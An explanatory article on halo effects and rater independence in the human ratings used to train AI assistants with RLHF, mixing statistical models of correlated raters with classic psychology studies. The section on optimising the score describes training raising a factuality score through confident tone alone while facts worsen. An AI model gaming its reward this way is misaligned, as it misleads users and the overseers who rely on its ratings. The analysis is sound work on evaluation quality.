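# Rater independence and halo effects in human ratings of AI assistants

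## How people's ratings are collected to train assistants

Assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. A model trained only to predict text tends to continue a question instead of answering it, so developers train it further. In part of this further training, people rate answers the model has written, and developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer that people rated highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Someone who likes an answer's tone may also mark its facts as correct. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and they observed it in ratings of people a century ago. Whether collecting the judgements separately helps depends on what could have influenced each one, and therefore on how the ratings are collected.

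### A rating task

In *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, a lecture at Brandeis University, Zhao (2026) gives students a task much like the ones paid raters do. The prompt is to explain opportunity cost to a high school student in two or three sentences. Answer A is formal. It defines opportunity cost as the potential benefit a person misses by choosing one alternative over another, gives the example of a Saturday spent studying instead of at a concert, and ends with a remark on economic decisions in private life and business. Answer B is shorter and chattier. It says opportunity cost is what you give up when you choose, so if you spend $15 on lunch, the cost is whatever else the money could have done for you, and it ends with an exclamation mark.

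Suppose that the form below the answers asks which of them is better, and then how accurate, how helpful and how safe each one is, on a scale from 1 to 5. The choice between the answers is a preference comparison. Accuracy, helpfulness and safety are criteria, single qualities that the rater has to judge. Developers usually define such words for their raters. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT built on the GPT-3 model, and print part of the instructions. A helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps with the task, a truthful one gives accurate information and does not mislead, and a harmless one does no physical, psychological or social harm. (Their own form asked for an overall mark from 1 to 7 and a list of yes-or-no flags.)

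Safety is easy to rate here because neither answer could hurt anyone, but accuracy takes more care. Economists count only the best forgone alternative as the opportunity cost, and the phrase "whatever else" in answer B makes this unclear. A rater who likes B because a teenager would understand it may overlook the problem and give it a 5 for accuracy.

A halo effect is the influence of an overall impression, or of one salient quality, on ratings of other qualities. It can lower ratings as well as raise them, as when a rater finds a response pompous and marks down its accuracy. A correlation between ratings of two qualities does not establish a halo effect, because good qualities often go together. For example, a writer who understands a subject tends to explain it more clearly. The part of the correlation that exists for this reason is called true halo, and the part that the rater adds is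 called illusory halo. A halo can be shared, as when a friendly tone raises most raters' marks for other qualities, or individual, as when one rater dislikes formal writing and marks down the accuracy of formal responses.

Rater independence means that the errors in one judgement do not help to predict the errors in another. An error here is the gap between the mark a rater gives and the mark the answer deserves. Competent raters will give similar marks to the same answer, but this does not make them dependent, because independence concerns only their errors. Two people who have never spoken may still make dependent errors if, for example, both overrate an answer's accuracy because they like its tone. Knowing one person's error then gives reason to expect the other's. The definition also applies to two judgements by the same person, such as the marks for accuracy and helpfulness on one form.

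### From a judgement to a tuned assistant

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the classic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then gather preference comparisons and use them to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single score for any answer to any prompt. In the last step, the assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote example answers for the first step and ranked answers for the second. The reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts with ranked answers, and the last step used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the raters' opinions influenced training on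 many answers they had never read.

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It ties the scores of two answers, r_A and r_B, to the chance that a rater will choose the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model scores answer A at 0.5 and answer B at 1.5, the difference r_A − r_B is −1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e), or about 0.27. Raters should then pick A in about 27 of 100 comparisons. With equal scores the split would be even, and with a difference of 2 it would be about 12 to 88. Only the difference matters, so scores of 10.5 and 11.5 would predict the same choices as 0.5 and 1.5.

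Training uses the formula to estimate scores from raters' choices. For each comparison, the reward model computes the probability of the choice the rater made, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked B and 1.31 if the rater picked A. The training algorithm adjusts the scores to reduce the average penalty over many thousands of comparisons.

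The calculation does not include the reasons for raters' choices. If 73 of 100 raters pick B, the best-fitting gap is 1 whether they chose it because it suits a teenager or because its tone persuaded them that it was correct. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the score represents whatever aspects of an answer the annotator was using, and that using the formula does not imply that human values are really a single number. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists what this one number has to combine: honesty and harmlessness, but also tone, format, length, the rater's culture and even the screen layout. Over many prompts, the reward model learns which features of a text went with being chosen. If friendly wording was one of them, it will raise the scores of answers that no human has seen, and the assistant will learn to use it.

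Raters can legitimately prefer friendly wording, and a question about which answer is better invites them to count it. The halo effect causes problems when someone needs one quality judged by itself, as when a developer treats accuracy ratings as evidence about accuracy or trains a separate reward model on each criterion. It can also distort the overall choice when the instructions say how to weigh the criteria. In the final evaluations of InstructGPT, labellers were to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks, though they had put helpfulness first when labelling the training data. Labellers can follow such a rule only if they judge truthfulness separately. If a pleasant answer also seems truer to them, they count its pleasantness a second time as truthfulness, even though truthfulness was supposed to outweigh it.

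The reward model might never be trained on the criterion marks in the form above. According to Lambert, common practice is to train on comparisons and keep ratings of single answers as supplementary information.

Since 2022, RLHF has become one part of a longer course of training that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. Some developers train the assistant directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a reward model, so, as Zhao points out, there is none to inspect for the raters' biases. Language models also do some of the rating, though how leading developers divide the work between people and models is not public. A person or a model still has to compare answers in all of these variants, except where a program does the checking.

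### Four meanings of "together"

Ratings can influence one another by several routes, and the advice to collect them "separately" means something different for each.

The form about opportunity cost uses joint rating, in which one rater judges several criteria of an answer on one form or in one sitting. The rater marks accuracy seconds after choosing B as the better answer, and is under some pressure to be consistent with that choice. In separate rating, each criterion is its own task, given to different raters or to the same raters at a different time. The person who rates accuracy then has no helpfulness rating to stay consistent with, but still reads the whole answer, so details such as the exclamation mark can still influence the accuracy rating.

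The same form also shows several answers side by side. Answer B may look better informed next to a careless answer than it would next to a page from a textbook. Raters can instead judge answers separately, by seeing one answer and marking it on a fixed scale. This is harder than comparing answers, as Zhao notes, and it doesn't directly produce the comparisons that the Bradley-Terry formula needs. Developers can build these afterwards by pairing the answer that got the highest mark with one that got a lower mark. They cannot get an absolute judgement from a comparison alone. Lambert stresses that the winning answer need not be correct, because all the answers on the screen may be wrong.

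Long rankings show clearly that comparisons from the same labeller are not independent. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers implies K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36, but all 36 come from one person ordering nine texts once. Ouyang and colleagues found that the comparisons within a task were strongly correlated. When they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted (it learned the particular examples rather than the general pattern) in a single pass, so they had to process all the comparisons for a prompt as one unit. This accounts for the repetition but doesn't correct the labeller's mistakes, and one misjudged answer still affects several comparisons.

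The length of a session can also affect ratings. A rater who has just seen ten poor answers may be generous to the eleventh, and Zhao gives the example of a tired rater who, after 200 pairs, picks whichever answer comes first. A change in a judgement caused by what the rater saw or answered earlier is called an order effect. Lambert observes that reward modelling treats the examples as independent, although a rater's preferences may shift while labelling them, and he lists the effect of this repetition as an open question about preference data. Short sessions with breaks and a different random order for each rater help keep judgements separate. Earlier answers can still affect each judgement, but random ordering prevents the same answer from always following the same one.

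Raters can also influence one another if they see each other's marks or discuss an answer before they submit. Keeping them independent means having everyone commit to a mark before learning anyone else's. Zhao's classroom exercise does this in part, since each group writes its criteria together but the members rate alone before comparing their marks. Sharing instructions is desirable because "accurate" would otherwise mean something different to each rater, but sharing verdicts reduces independence. The two are not always easy to separate in practice. Ouyang and colleagues answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room, where a reply about a difficult case can both clarify the instructions and reveal how someone would mark that case.

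Removing one of these influences does not remove the others. A developer might assign accuracy to one team and safety to another, but still show both teams the answers in pairs, 200 in one sitting. Raters who never meet cannot sway each other, but each can still produce a halo effect when scoring several criteria on the same form. Showing answers one at a time does not stop a rater who scores three criteria in a row from letting one score affect the next. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that ratings were "independent" unless they know which of these influences the developers removed.

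### Agreement and accuracy

Researchers usually check rating quality by measuring inter-rater agreement, the degree to which different people give the same answer the same mark. The simplest measure is the share of items on which their marks match. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, while two people choosing at random between two answers would agree about half the time.

The amount of agreement expected by chance varies with the task. Cohen's kappa corrects for it: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. In *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark on wording in news articles that may bias readers, two annotators looked for appeals to popularity in 50 articles; one found three and the other four. They agreed on 45 articles, or 90%. But because both almost always answered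 "no", p_e is 0.87 and kappa is only 0.23. For rare faults, such as dangerous advice in ordinary conversations, a high percentage of agreement may show little more than that both raters usually answer "no".

Even a high kappa would not show that the raters are right. If ten people mark the two opportunity-cost answers for accuracy, and all give B the higher mark because they like its tone, they agree perfectly but all make the same error. Kappa corrects for agreement that comes from chance, not for agreement that comes from a shared halo effect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and if most labellers do so, their agreement will be high. Zhao therefore advises checking for shared systematic biases that high agreement might mask. Low agreement is ambiguous too, since two sensible people can differ on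 questions of taste without either being wrong.

Measuring raters' accuracy requires a standard from outside the group. *Play Favorites* (2025), a paper on language models that overrate their own output, reports agreement and accuracy separately. Three raters marked each answer, and all three gave the same mark 81% of the time. A more expert team supplied reference marks for 210 randomly chosen answers, and the raters matched these 91% of the time on average. The second figure is better evidence of accuracy, but it depends on the experts' judgment. They read the same answers and may have liked the same things about them. Some criteria have a firmer standard. For example, a checker can look up the definition of opportunity cost in an economics textbook without judging the answer's style.

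## What independent judgements gain in statistical theory

One way to compensate for an unreliable rater is to average several people's ratings of the same answer. If one rater scores the answer's accuracy half a point too high and another scores it half a point too low, the errors cancel. But if both score it half a point too high because they like its tone, the average is also half a point too high. How much a panel improves on a single rater therefore depends on how strongly the raters' errors correlate.

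### What a panel of raters is worth

Suppose that K raters mark the accuracy of many answers. Each rater's errors average zero and have variance σ² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two raters correlate at ρ. The error of the panel's average is the sum of the K errors divided by K. The variance of that sum contains K terms of σ², one for each rater, and K(K − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each rater paired with each other rater. Dividing by K² gives:

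variance of the panel's error = σ²(1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

For n independent raters ρ is zero, and the variance is σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives the number of independent raters that the panel is worth, its effective number:

n = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Five raters whose errors correlate at 0.3 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 2.3, independent raters. Ten are equivalent to 2.7, and a hundred to just under 3.3. As the panel grows, the equivalent number of independent raters approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between raters' errors. Here that limit is about 3.3.

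Adding raters can reduce error only so far because raters share part of their error. The shared part has variance ρσ², and the part specific to each rater has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging K raters divides the second variance by K but leaves the first unchanged. With ρ at 0.3, averaging five raters reduces the error variance to 44% of a single rater's, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it to 30%.

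In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived upper bounds on how much a decision maker can learn from several sources with correlated errors, and remarked that these bounds "tend to be remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) pointed out in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* that the next expert consulted usually adds surprisingly little. In the example above, the second rater adds the equivalent of 0.54 independent raters and the sixth adds 0.13.

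The formula requires the correlation between raters' errors, not between their marks. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu describe thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast how many advertising pages it would sell. Their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. If their errors had correlated that strongly, the thirteen would have been worth 1.6 independent forecasters. But competent forecasters, like competent raters, also agree because they are often right, so the group could have been worth more than that.

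Broomell and Budescu also model where such correlations come from, treating an opinion as a weighted average of cues plus random noise. In their model, two judges who rely on entirely different cues will still give similar opinions if the cues are correlated. For example, if confident wording and tidy layout tend to occur in the same answers, a rater swayed by the wording and a rater swayed by the layout will overrate the same answers.

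### What the effective number leaves out

Researchers have applied the formula to panels of language models that judge answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine such judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the correlation between judges averaged 0.49 on two datasets, which limits a panel of any size to the equivalent of about two independent judges. Adding judges beyond about three brought little further benefit.

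Ignoring the dependence between judges can change the result of an evaluation. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten language-model judges choose between pairs of answers for which they had reference labels. The judges' errors correlated at 0.21 on average, so the ten gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of the comparisons between systems, a test that counted every vote as a separate observation found a significant difference, but a test that counted each pair of answers once did not.

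Yet Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of independent judges does not predict how often the majority is right. Three leading models from different companies made strongly correlated errors (0.56) and were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, but their majority vote was correct on 93.3% of pairs. A panel of eleven stronger and weaker models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and its majority vote was correct on 91.5%.

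Part of the explanation may be that the formula compares a panel's error with that of its own typical member. In the five-rater example, with σ² set to 1, the shared part of the error has variance 0.3 and the individual part 0.7. If better instructions halve the variance of the individual part, the panel's error variance falls from 0.44 to 0.37, so its average becomes more accurate. But the shared part now makes up a larger fraction of each person's error, so ρ rises to 0.46 and the effective number drops from 2.3 to 1.8. A developer who chose between the two panels by effective number alone would therefore pick the less accurate one.

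An average correlation also does not show which judges share errors with each other. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a smaller group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

### Adding an impression to the rating

So far each person has given one mark. To represent a halo effect, the error needs a part that carries over from one criterion to another:

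rating = true quality on the criterion + impression + noise

The impression is one number for each rater and answer, and it affects every mark the rater gives that answer, while the noise differs from mark to mark. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, use a similar statistical model for ratings by online workers. In their model, a text's real quality influences the impression, as it surely does in practice. In the simpler version here, the impression is only the part of a rater's liking that the answer's quality does not justify, and it is unrelated to the true qualities.

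The simple version also lets the size of the impression vary independently of how strongly the true qualities correlate. Research on job performance offers some support for this. *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error* (Solomonson and Lance, 1997) found no relationship between the two.

In an example with two criteria, accuracy and helpfulness, true quality has a variance of 1 on each and a covariance of 0.2 between them, so the true correlation is 0.20. The impression and the noise each have a variance of 0.5, so any single rating has a variance of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.

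In joint rating, one person gives both marks, so the same impression enters both. The covariance is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and the correlation between the ratings is 0.7/2 = 0.35. Someone who took the ratings at face value would conclude that accuracy and helpfulness are much more closely related than they are. The halo contributes 0.5/2 = 0.25 to the observed correlation, which is more than the 0.15 difference between the observed correlation and the true one of 0.20. The real connection contributes only 0.2/2 = 0.10, because the impression and the noise increase the variance of the ratings.

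In separate rating, one person rates accuracy and another rates helpfulness. If each person's impression is entirely their own, the two impressions are unrelated and drop out of the covariance. The correlation is then 0.2/2 = 0.10, half the true value. Separate rating removes the false connection, but the impressions and the noise still add variance to each rating, which lowers the correlation. *Magnitude and Moderators of Bias in Observer Ratings*, a review of 79 studies, describes this weakening of observed associations as the typical result of rater bias.

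If all raters share half of the impression's variance, the covariance is 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 and the correlation is 0.225. If they share the whole impression, the correlation is 0.35 again, so dividing the work between two people has not reduced it.

The half-shared result is close to the true 0.20 only by coincidence, because the shared impression raises the correlation about as much as the other errors lower it. The match would be exact if 40% of the impression's variance were shared. A correct correlation between separately collected ratings therefore does not prove that the raters were free of halo.

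These variances are invented, but published estimates give some idea of how large real halo effects are. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, estimate that halo inflated the correlations between aspects of job performance by 33% when supervisors did the rating and by 63% when peers did. These figures allow for other sources of measurement error. Without noise, joint rating in the example would give a correlation of 0.47, more than double the true one, so the example assumes a stronger halo effect than either estimate.

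It is harder to establish how much of an impression raters share. *The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings* (2009) concluded that halo in personality ratings was mainly unique to each rater. But people who rate someone's personality have usually met that person on different occasions, whereas raters of an assistant's answer all read the same words, so the shared portion could well be larger for text. Comparisons between raters also tend to miss this portion. The review of 79 studies attributed an average of 37% of score variance to differences in how raters used the scale and in how they judged the same person. An impression that every rater forms creates no such differences, so this kind of analysis would count it as genuine quality.

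### More raters for each answer

Panels change the comparison between joint and separate rating. Let K people rate each criterion, and average their marks. In joint rating the same K people mark both criteria, and in separate rating each criterion has its own K people. The variance of an average mark is the same in both cases:

1 + shared impression + (individual impression + noise) / K

For separate panels, the covariance between the two averages is 0.2 plus the variance of the shared impression. For a joint panel, it also includes the variance of the individual impression divided by K. Dividing the covariance by the variance of an average gives the correlations below.

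| Raters per criterion | Joint, halo individual | Separate, halo individual | Joint, halo half shared | Separate, halo half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.100 | 0.350 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.275 | 0.150 | 0.356 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.357 | 0.321 |
| 10 | 0.227 | 0.182 | 0.358 | 0.340 |
| No limit | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.360 | 0.360 |

If the halo is wholly individual, both methods approach the true correlation as panels grow, joint rating from above and separate rating from below. If half of it is shared, both end at 0.45/1.25 = 0.36, because individual halo averages out and shared halo remains. Enlarging the separate panels then moves the correlation away from the true value, because averaging removes the noise that had been masking the shared halo.

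The difference between the two methods is 0.125 with one rater per criterion, 0.036 with five and 0.019 with ten. Separation therefore helps most when each answer has few raters. With dozens of raters, averaging across a joint panel already removes nearly everything that separation would.

Under this model, having different people rate each criterion helps only when a developer combines the marks, for example by adding them into an overall score. A mark from someone who rates only accuracy still contains the same impression and the same amount of noise. On a joint form, the errors in one person's accuracy and helpfulness marks correlate at 0.5, so by the effective-number formula the two marks are worth 1.33 independent ones. Marks from two people are worth 1.6 if the halo is half shared and 2 if it is wholly individual.

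On a fixed budget, the joint form can even give the smaller error. Ito and Kashima paid workers $0.02 to rate a text on one criterion and $0.05 to rate it on all five, so a full set of separate marks cost twice as much as a joint one. At those prices, ten people filling in the joint form cost the same as five people rating each criterion separately. With the half-shared halo, the error variance of the average accuracy mark is 0.325 for the joint panel and 0.40 for the separate one.

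Another option is to keep the joint form and estimate the impressions afterwards. If one worker gives a text higher marks than other workers do on every criterion, a statistical model can attribute part of the excess to that worker's impression. Ito and Kashima tried this on restaurant reviews rated by five to ten workers. At every panel size, their full model tracked a text's underlying quality better than a model without impressions. The correlation was 0.42 rather than 0.34 with five workers, and 0.60 rather than 0.31 with ten. Results for the individual criteria were erratic, and on a second set of texts the full model often did worse on those criteria.

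This method, too, can only deal with individual halo. The statistical model cannot separate an impression that all workers form from quality. Ito and Kashima had no independent measure of quality either, and used as their standard the average of 100 separate ratings, which contains hardly any individual halo but all of the shared halo.

### If splitting the form changes the impression

The comparisons above between joint and separate rating assume that splitting the form leaves the size of the impression unchanged, but splitting could make it smaller or larger. A person asked only about accuracy may read for facts and pay less attention to tone. Someone who enjoyed an answer but has nowhere to record that may instead express it through the accuracy mark.

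This assumption affects the results considerably. Suppose that separate rating cuts the variance of the impression from 0.5 to 0.2, with half of it still shared between raters. With one rater per criterion, the correlation falls from 0.225 to 0.18. With very many raters, it approaches 0.27 under separate rating and 0.36 under joint rating, so the two methods no longer converge, and adding raters to joint panels cannot match the benefit of separation. If the variance rose to 0.8 instead, the correlation for large separate panels would approach 0.43, which is worse than for joint panels.

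Ito and Kashima's data suggest that the form does make a difference. If it affected neither the impression nor the noise, a worker's marks on one criterion should vary across texts by the same amount under both methods. For restaurant reviews, the average variance was 0.95 when workers rated one criterion at a time and 0.74 when they rated all five together. For personal profiles, it was 1.02 and 0.91. Workers also kept more to the middle of the scale on the joint form, which may fully explain the lower variances. We can't tell from the variances alone whether workers compressed the scale uniformly or their impressions changed, but only a change in impressions would affect the correlations. Ito and Kashima accept that their separate tasks did not completely remove global impressions. Correlations measured under both methods are better evidence on this point than the arithmetic.

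### When training optimises the score

Suppose a developer trains a reward model to predict factuality ratings from the text alone. The model cannot predict noise, and individual impressions largely cancel over many raters, so with enough data its score approaches the factual quality of an answer plus the impression that raters share. More ratings of the same kind make the score a better estimate of that sum, but they do not remove the shared impression. Using separate raters for factuality does not remove it either if those raters form the same impression.

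The shared impression does limited damage as long as the score is used only to select among existing answers, because the high scorers are mostly accurate answers. In the half-shared example, factual quality has a variance of 1 and the shared impression 0.25. If both are normally distributed, an answer that scores one point above average is, on average, 0.8 points better in its facts and 0.2 points better in the impression it makes.

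Training the assistant is different because it changes how the answers are written. The variances describe the answers that people rated, and later answers may have a different mix of impression and factual quality. A point of either adds the same amount to the score, and the training algorithm cannot distinguish them, so it will favour whichever is easier to increase. For example, an assistant that lacks a piece of knowledge may be unable to get the fact right but can still learn to sound confident.

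Optimisation can thus raise the factuality score by improving the impression alone, though experiments on trained models are needed to show how far this happens in real assistants. A second score offers little protection. If the developer also trains a helpfulness model on ratings influenced by the same impression, a better tone will raise both scores, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The facts can even get worse. A change in style that lowers factual quality by 0.3 points and improves the impression by 0.5 raises the factuality score by 0.2, and training will reinforce it.

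## Halo effects in psychology and attempts to reduce them

The calculations above assume a size for the rater's impression. Psychologists have had to find such impressions in real ratings, mostly of soldiers, employees and teachers, and Saal (1980) traces mentions of the halo effect back to 1909. The forms for rating people look much like those for rating texts, and an experimenter can likewise change one quality of a person, keep the rest the same and see which ratings change.

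### Officers, a lecturer and an essay

Thorndike (1920) named the halo effect after studying how army officers rated other servicemen on physique, intelligence, leadership and character. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's marks for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. Thorndike thought such correlations "too high and too even". One would expect intelligence to correlate much more strongly with leadership than with physique, but the two figures differed by only 0.07. When eight judges rated the same men, their marks for flying, which Thorndike regarded as a specialised skill, correlated at 0.67 on average with their marks for general ability as an officer.

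These figures include no tests of the men's actual intelligence or character, so the case for a halo effect depends on how strongly one thinks such qualities should correlate. Comparing raters gives slightly firmer evidence. Ratings of physique and intelligence correlated at 0.51 for the first rater but at only 0.31, on average, for the next three raters Thorndike studied. Unless these raters were judging very different groups of men, part of the 0.51 correlation came from how the first rater judged them.

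A better test changes raters' overall impression while keeping the rated quality the same. For *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) filmed two interviews with the same college teacher, a French-speaking Belgian with a pronounced accent in English. In one he was warm, and said that he enjoyed class discussion and that students seemed to like the papers he set. In the other he was cold, allowed little discussion, and gave weekly quizzes because he did not trust students to do the reading. Half of the 118 University of Michigan students watched the warm interview and half the cold one, each about seven minutes long. They then rated, on eight-point scales, how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing or irritating they would find his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

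Liking averaged 5.48 after the warm interview and 3.18 after the cold one. A large majority of the warm group found the man's appearance appealing, while a large majority of the cold group found it irritating. Opinions of his mannerisms differed in the same direction. The warm group split about evenly on his accent, and the cold group overwhelmingly disliked it. The published test statistics imply that the two groups differed by about 1.6 standard deviations in liking, 0.9 in ratings of appearance, and 0.7 in ratings of mannerisms and accent. His manner therefore affected ratings of these three attributes roughly half as much as it affected liking.

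The teacher may have smiled more when he acted warm. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms only trivially higher in the warm version. A moderate difference could go undetected in a group this small, and the students could not hear whether he softened his accent. Still, the result makes it unlikely that his looks and gestures explain most of the effect.

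The students did not recognise what had happened. Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them whether liking the teacher had affected their ratings of his appearance, mannerisms and accent, and most said that it had not. They asked another 56 whether these attributes had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold interview tended to answer that the attributes had made them like him less. Since the two groups liked him differently because of what he said, these students seem to have had the influence backwards. They may have been partly right, though, because if his accent really was unpleasant, the warm group failed to notice its effect. Most students kept to their denials when the experimenters pressed them. One insisted that she had judged his appearance before he began to talk.

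The simplest remedy is to instruct raters to judge each quality separately, but raters would then have to correct for an influence that most of these students did not believe was affecting them.

Two features of the questionnaire limit what we can learn from the experiment about separate rating. First, it asked how students would feel about the teacher's accent if they took his course. Students who dislike a teacher may correctly predict that his accent will annoy them, which is different from making an error about a fact. Second, it asked how much they liked the teacher before it asked about his accent, so they had just committed to an overall opinion when they rated the accent, and no group rated the accent alone.

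Landy and Sigall (1974) tested whether a writer's appearance affects ratings of her work. Sixty male students each marked either a well-written or a poor essay from 1 to 9. The essay came with a photograph of its supposed author, who was either an attractive or an unattractive woman, or with no photograph. The good essay averaged 6.7 with the attractive author, 6.6 with no photograph and 5.9 with the unattractive author. The poor essay averaged 5.2 with the attractive author and 4.7 with no photograph, so the attractive photograph raised the poor essay's mark more than the good essay's. The gap between the attractive and unattractive authors was also wider for the poor essay.

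Nisbett and Wilson did not count this as a halo effect in the strict sense, because the photograph changed one quality rather than an overall opinion, and the students marked a piece of work rather than a person. It does fit the wider definition, which includes the influence of one salient quality. The experiment also differs from many others on attractiveness because the students had the whole essay in front of them. Dion, Berscheid and Walster (1972), for instance, showed sixty students only photographs and asked them to guess the characters and futures of the people pictured. These students expected attractive people to have better personalities, happier marriages and better jobs, but also to be worse parents. With no other information, they had to rely on their beliefs about what goes with good looks.

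A rater who can't check a claim in an assistant's answer has to guess its accuracy from what is visible, such as confident wording, much as Dion's students guessed at character from a face. A rater who knows the subject is more like the readers of the essay, who had all they needed to judge it and were still somewhat influenced by the photograph.

### What correlated ratings can prove

Outside the laboratory, researchers often have only the ratings, so they came to measure halo by the correlations between criteria. *Procedures in employment psychology* lists the absence of halo as a reason to prefer one rating method to another. But part of any such correlation may be true halo, meaning that the traits themselves are correlated. Nisbett and Wilson point out that this may be the case even for personality and looks.

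They also describe how two judgements can correlate without either influencing the other. A football player likes hearty men and thinks brawn is handsome, while a drama student prefers wit and a lean, ascetic look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, each rater will give a man similar marks for likability and looks, even though the two raters favour different men. Similarly, a rater who finds short answers both clearer and more helpful could give correlated marks for clarity and helpfulness without one judgement affecting the other.

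Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) reviewed the research and concluded that all the major elements of the usual conception of halo were wrong or problematic. They proposed a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research, because researchers had not managed to separate true from illusory halo. For example, researchers should not treat a fall in correlations between criteria as evidence that rater training worked.

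The earlier two-criterion example shows why. Joint rating gave a correlation of 0.35, while the true correlation was 0.20. Suppose a new form confuses the raters and doubles the noise in each mark. The correlation drops to 0.7/2.5, or 0.28. The lower correlation suggests that the new form has reduced halo, but the raters' overall impression affects their marks as much as before, and every mark is less accurate.

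Murphy, Jako and Anhalt also doubted that halo always does harm. According to Michela (2022), in *Toward understanding and quantifying halo in students' evaluation of teaching*, they allowed that halo could improve supervisors' ratings of employees, because a supervisor knows the job and the worker well. An overall opinion based on months of observation may be more reliable than a quick mark for punctuality. If that opinion influences every mark, it widens the differences between good and bad workers' marks but obscures each worker's strengths and weaknesses. The harm from halo therefore depends on how the ratings are used. Halo might be tolerable when deciding which of two answers is better, provided that the overall impression is sound, but much less so when finding out whether an answer is accurate.

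Michela rejects this defence for student ratings of teachers. The literature reviews he cites conclude that students do not base their ratings on how effectively they have learned, so their overall opinion is not based on such knowledge.

### Comparing ratings with something outside them

An independent measure of the rated quality avoids much of this dispute, but one is seldom available. *Quantifying halo effects in students' evaluation of teaching* (Cannon and Cipriani, 2021) used university records of seats and student enrolment as such a measure. Course questionnaires in Italy ask whether the lecture theatre is adequate, that is, whether students can see, hear and find a seat. At the university studied, administrators allocated rooms more or less at random, and lecturers could not ask for a different one. Student Voice AI's *Halo effects and useful detail in teaching evaluations* reports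 that the main data covered 50,806 evaluations from 12,534 students, with detailed room information for 61 teaching units.

Replying to Michela's criticism of their work, Cannon and Cipriani (2023) restated that ratings of the room correlated at between 0.26 and 0.34 with answers to the other questions. Cannon and Cipriani had expected a correlation of zero or slightly below, because good lecturers did not get better rooms and popular ones may have had more crowded rooms. They therefore regard the positive correlations as strong evidence of halo.

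Some of this correlation could still be true halo. Random allocation keeps good teachers from being systematically assigned to good rooms, but a bad room can still spoil a lecture. A student who can't hear may fairly report that the explanations were unclear. Students who mark everything generously would also produce positive correlations, whatever they thought of the course as a whole.

Despite the halo, the room marks contained information about the rooms. Across the 61 units, the other answers and the ratio of seats to students together accounted for 46% of the variation in average room marks. Adding which campus the unit was on raised this to 68%. Michela objected that a campus is not a measure of room size. Cannon and Cipriani answered that the question was always about room quality, which differed between the campuses, but they also analysed each campus separately. On the larger campus,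 with 37 units, the other answers alone accounted for 42% of the variation, and adding the seat ratio raised this to 65%. On the smaller campus, with 24 units, the seat ratio added almost nothing. Cannon and Cipriani call this difference a puzzle and suggest that seats may be a poorer guide to room quality on the smaller campus.

They also infer that halo was about equally strong on both campuses, because the other answers accounted for 42% of the variation on one and 44% on the other. This inference is weak because the analysis used twelve other answers and only 24 units, and twelve unrelated variables would be expected to account for about half of the variation by chance. After the standard correction for the number of variables, the other answers account for 13% of the variation on the larger campus and none on the smaller. Averaging over a unit's students may have cancelled most of their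 individual halo, as it does in the panels described earlier. Either way, the correlations between answers are better evidence of halo than these percentages.

The study shows that ratings of whether one can find a seat can be useful even when they are contaminated. Michela doubts that this extends to ratings of teaching, citing a review by Cooper (1981), which held that raters show least halo on specific, concrete criteria. Whether one can find a seat is a very concrete question, while "clear" explanations and "adequate" materials leave much more to interpretation. By this reasoning, asking raters whether an answer contains a particular false statement should produce less halo than asking them to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5.

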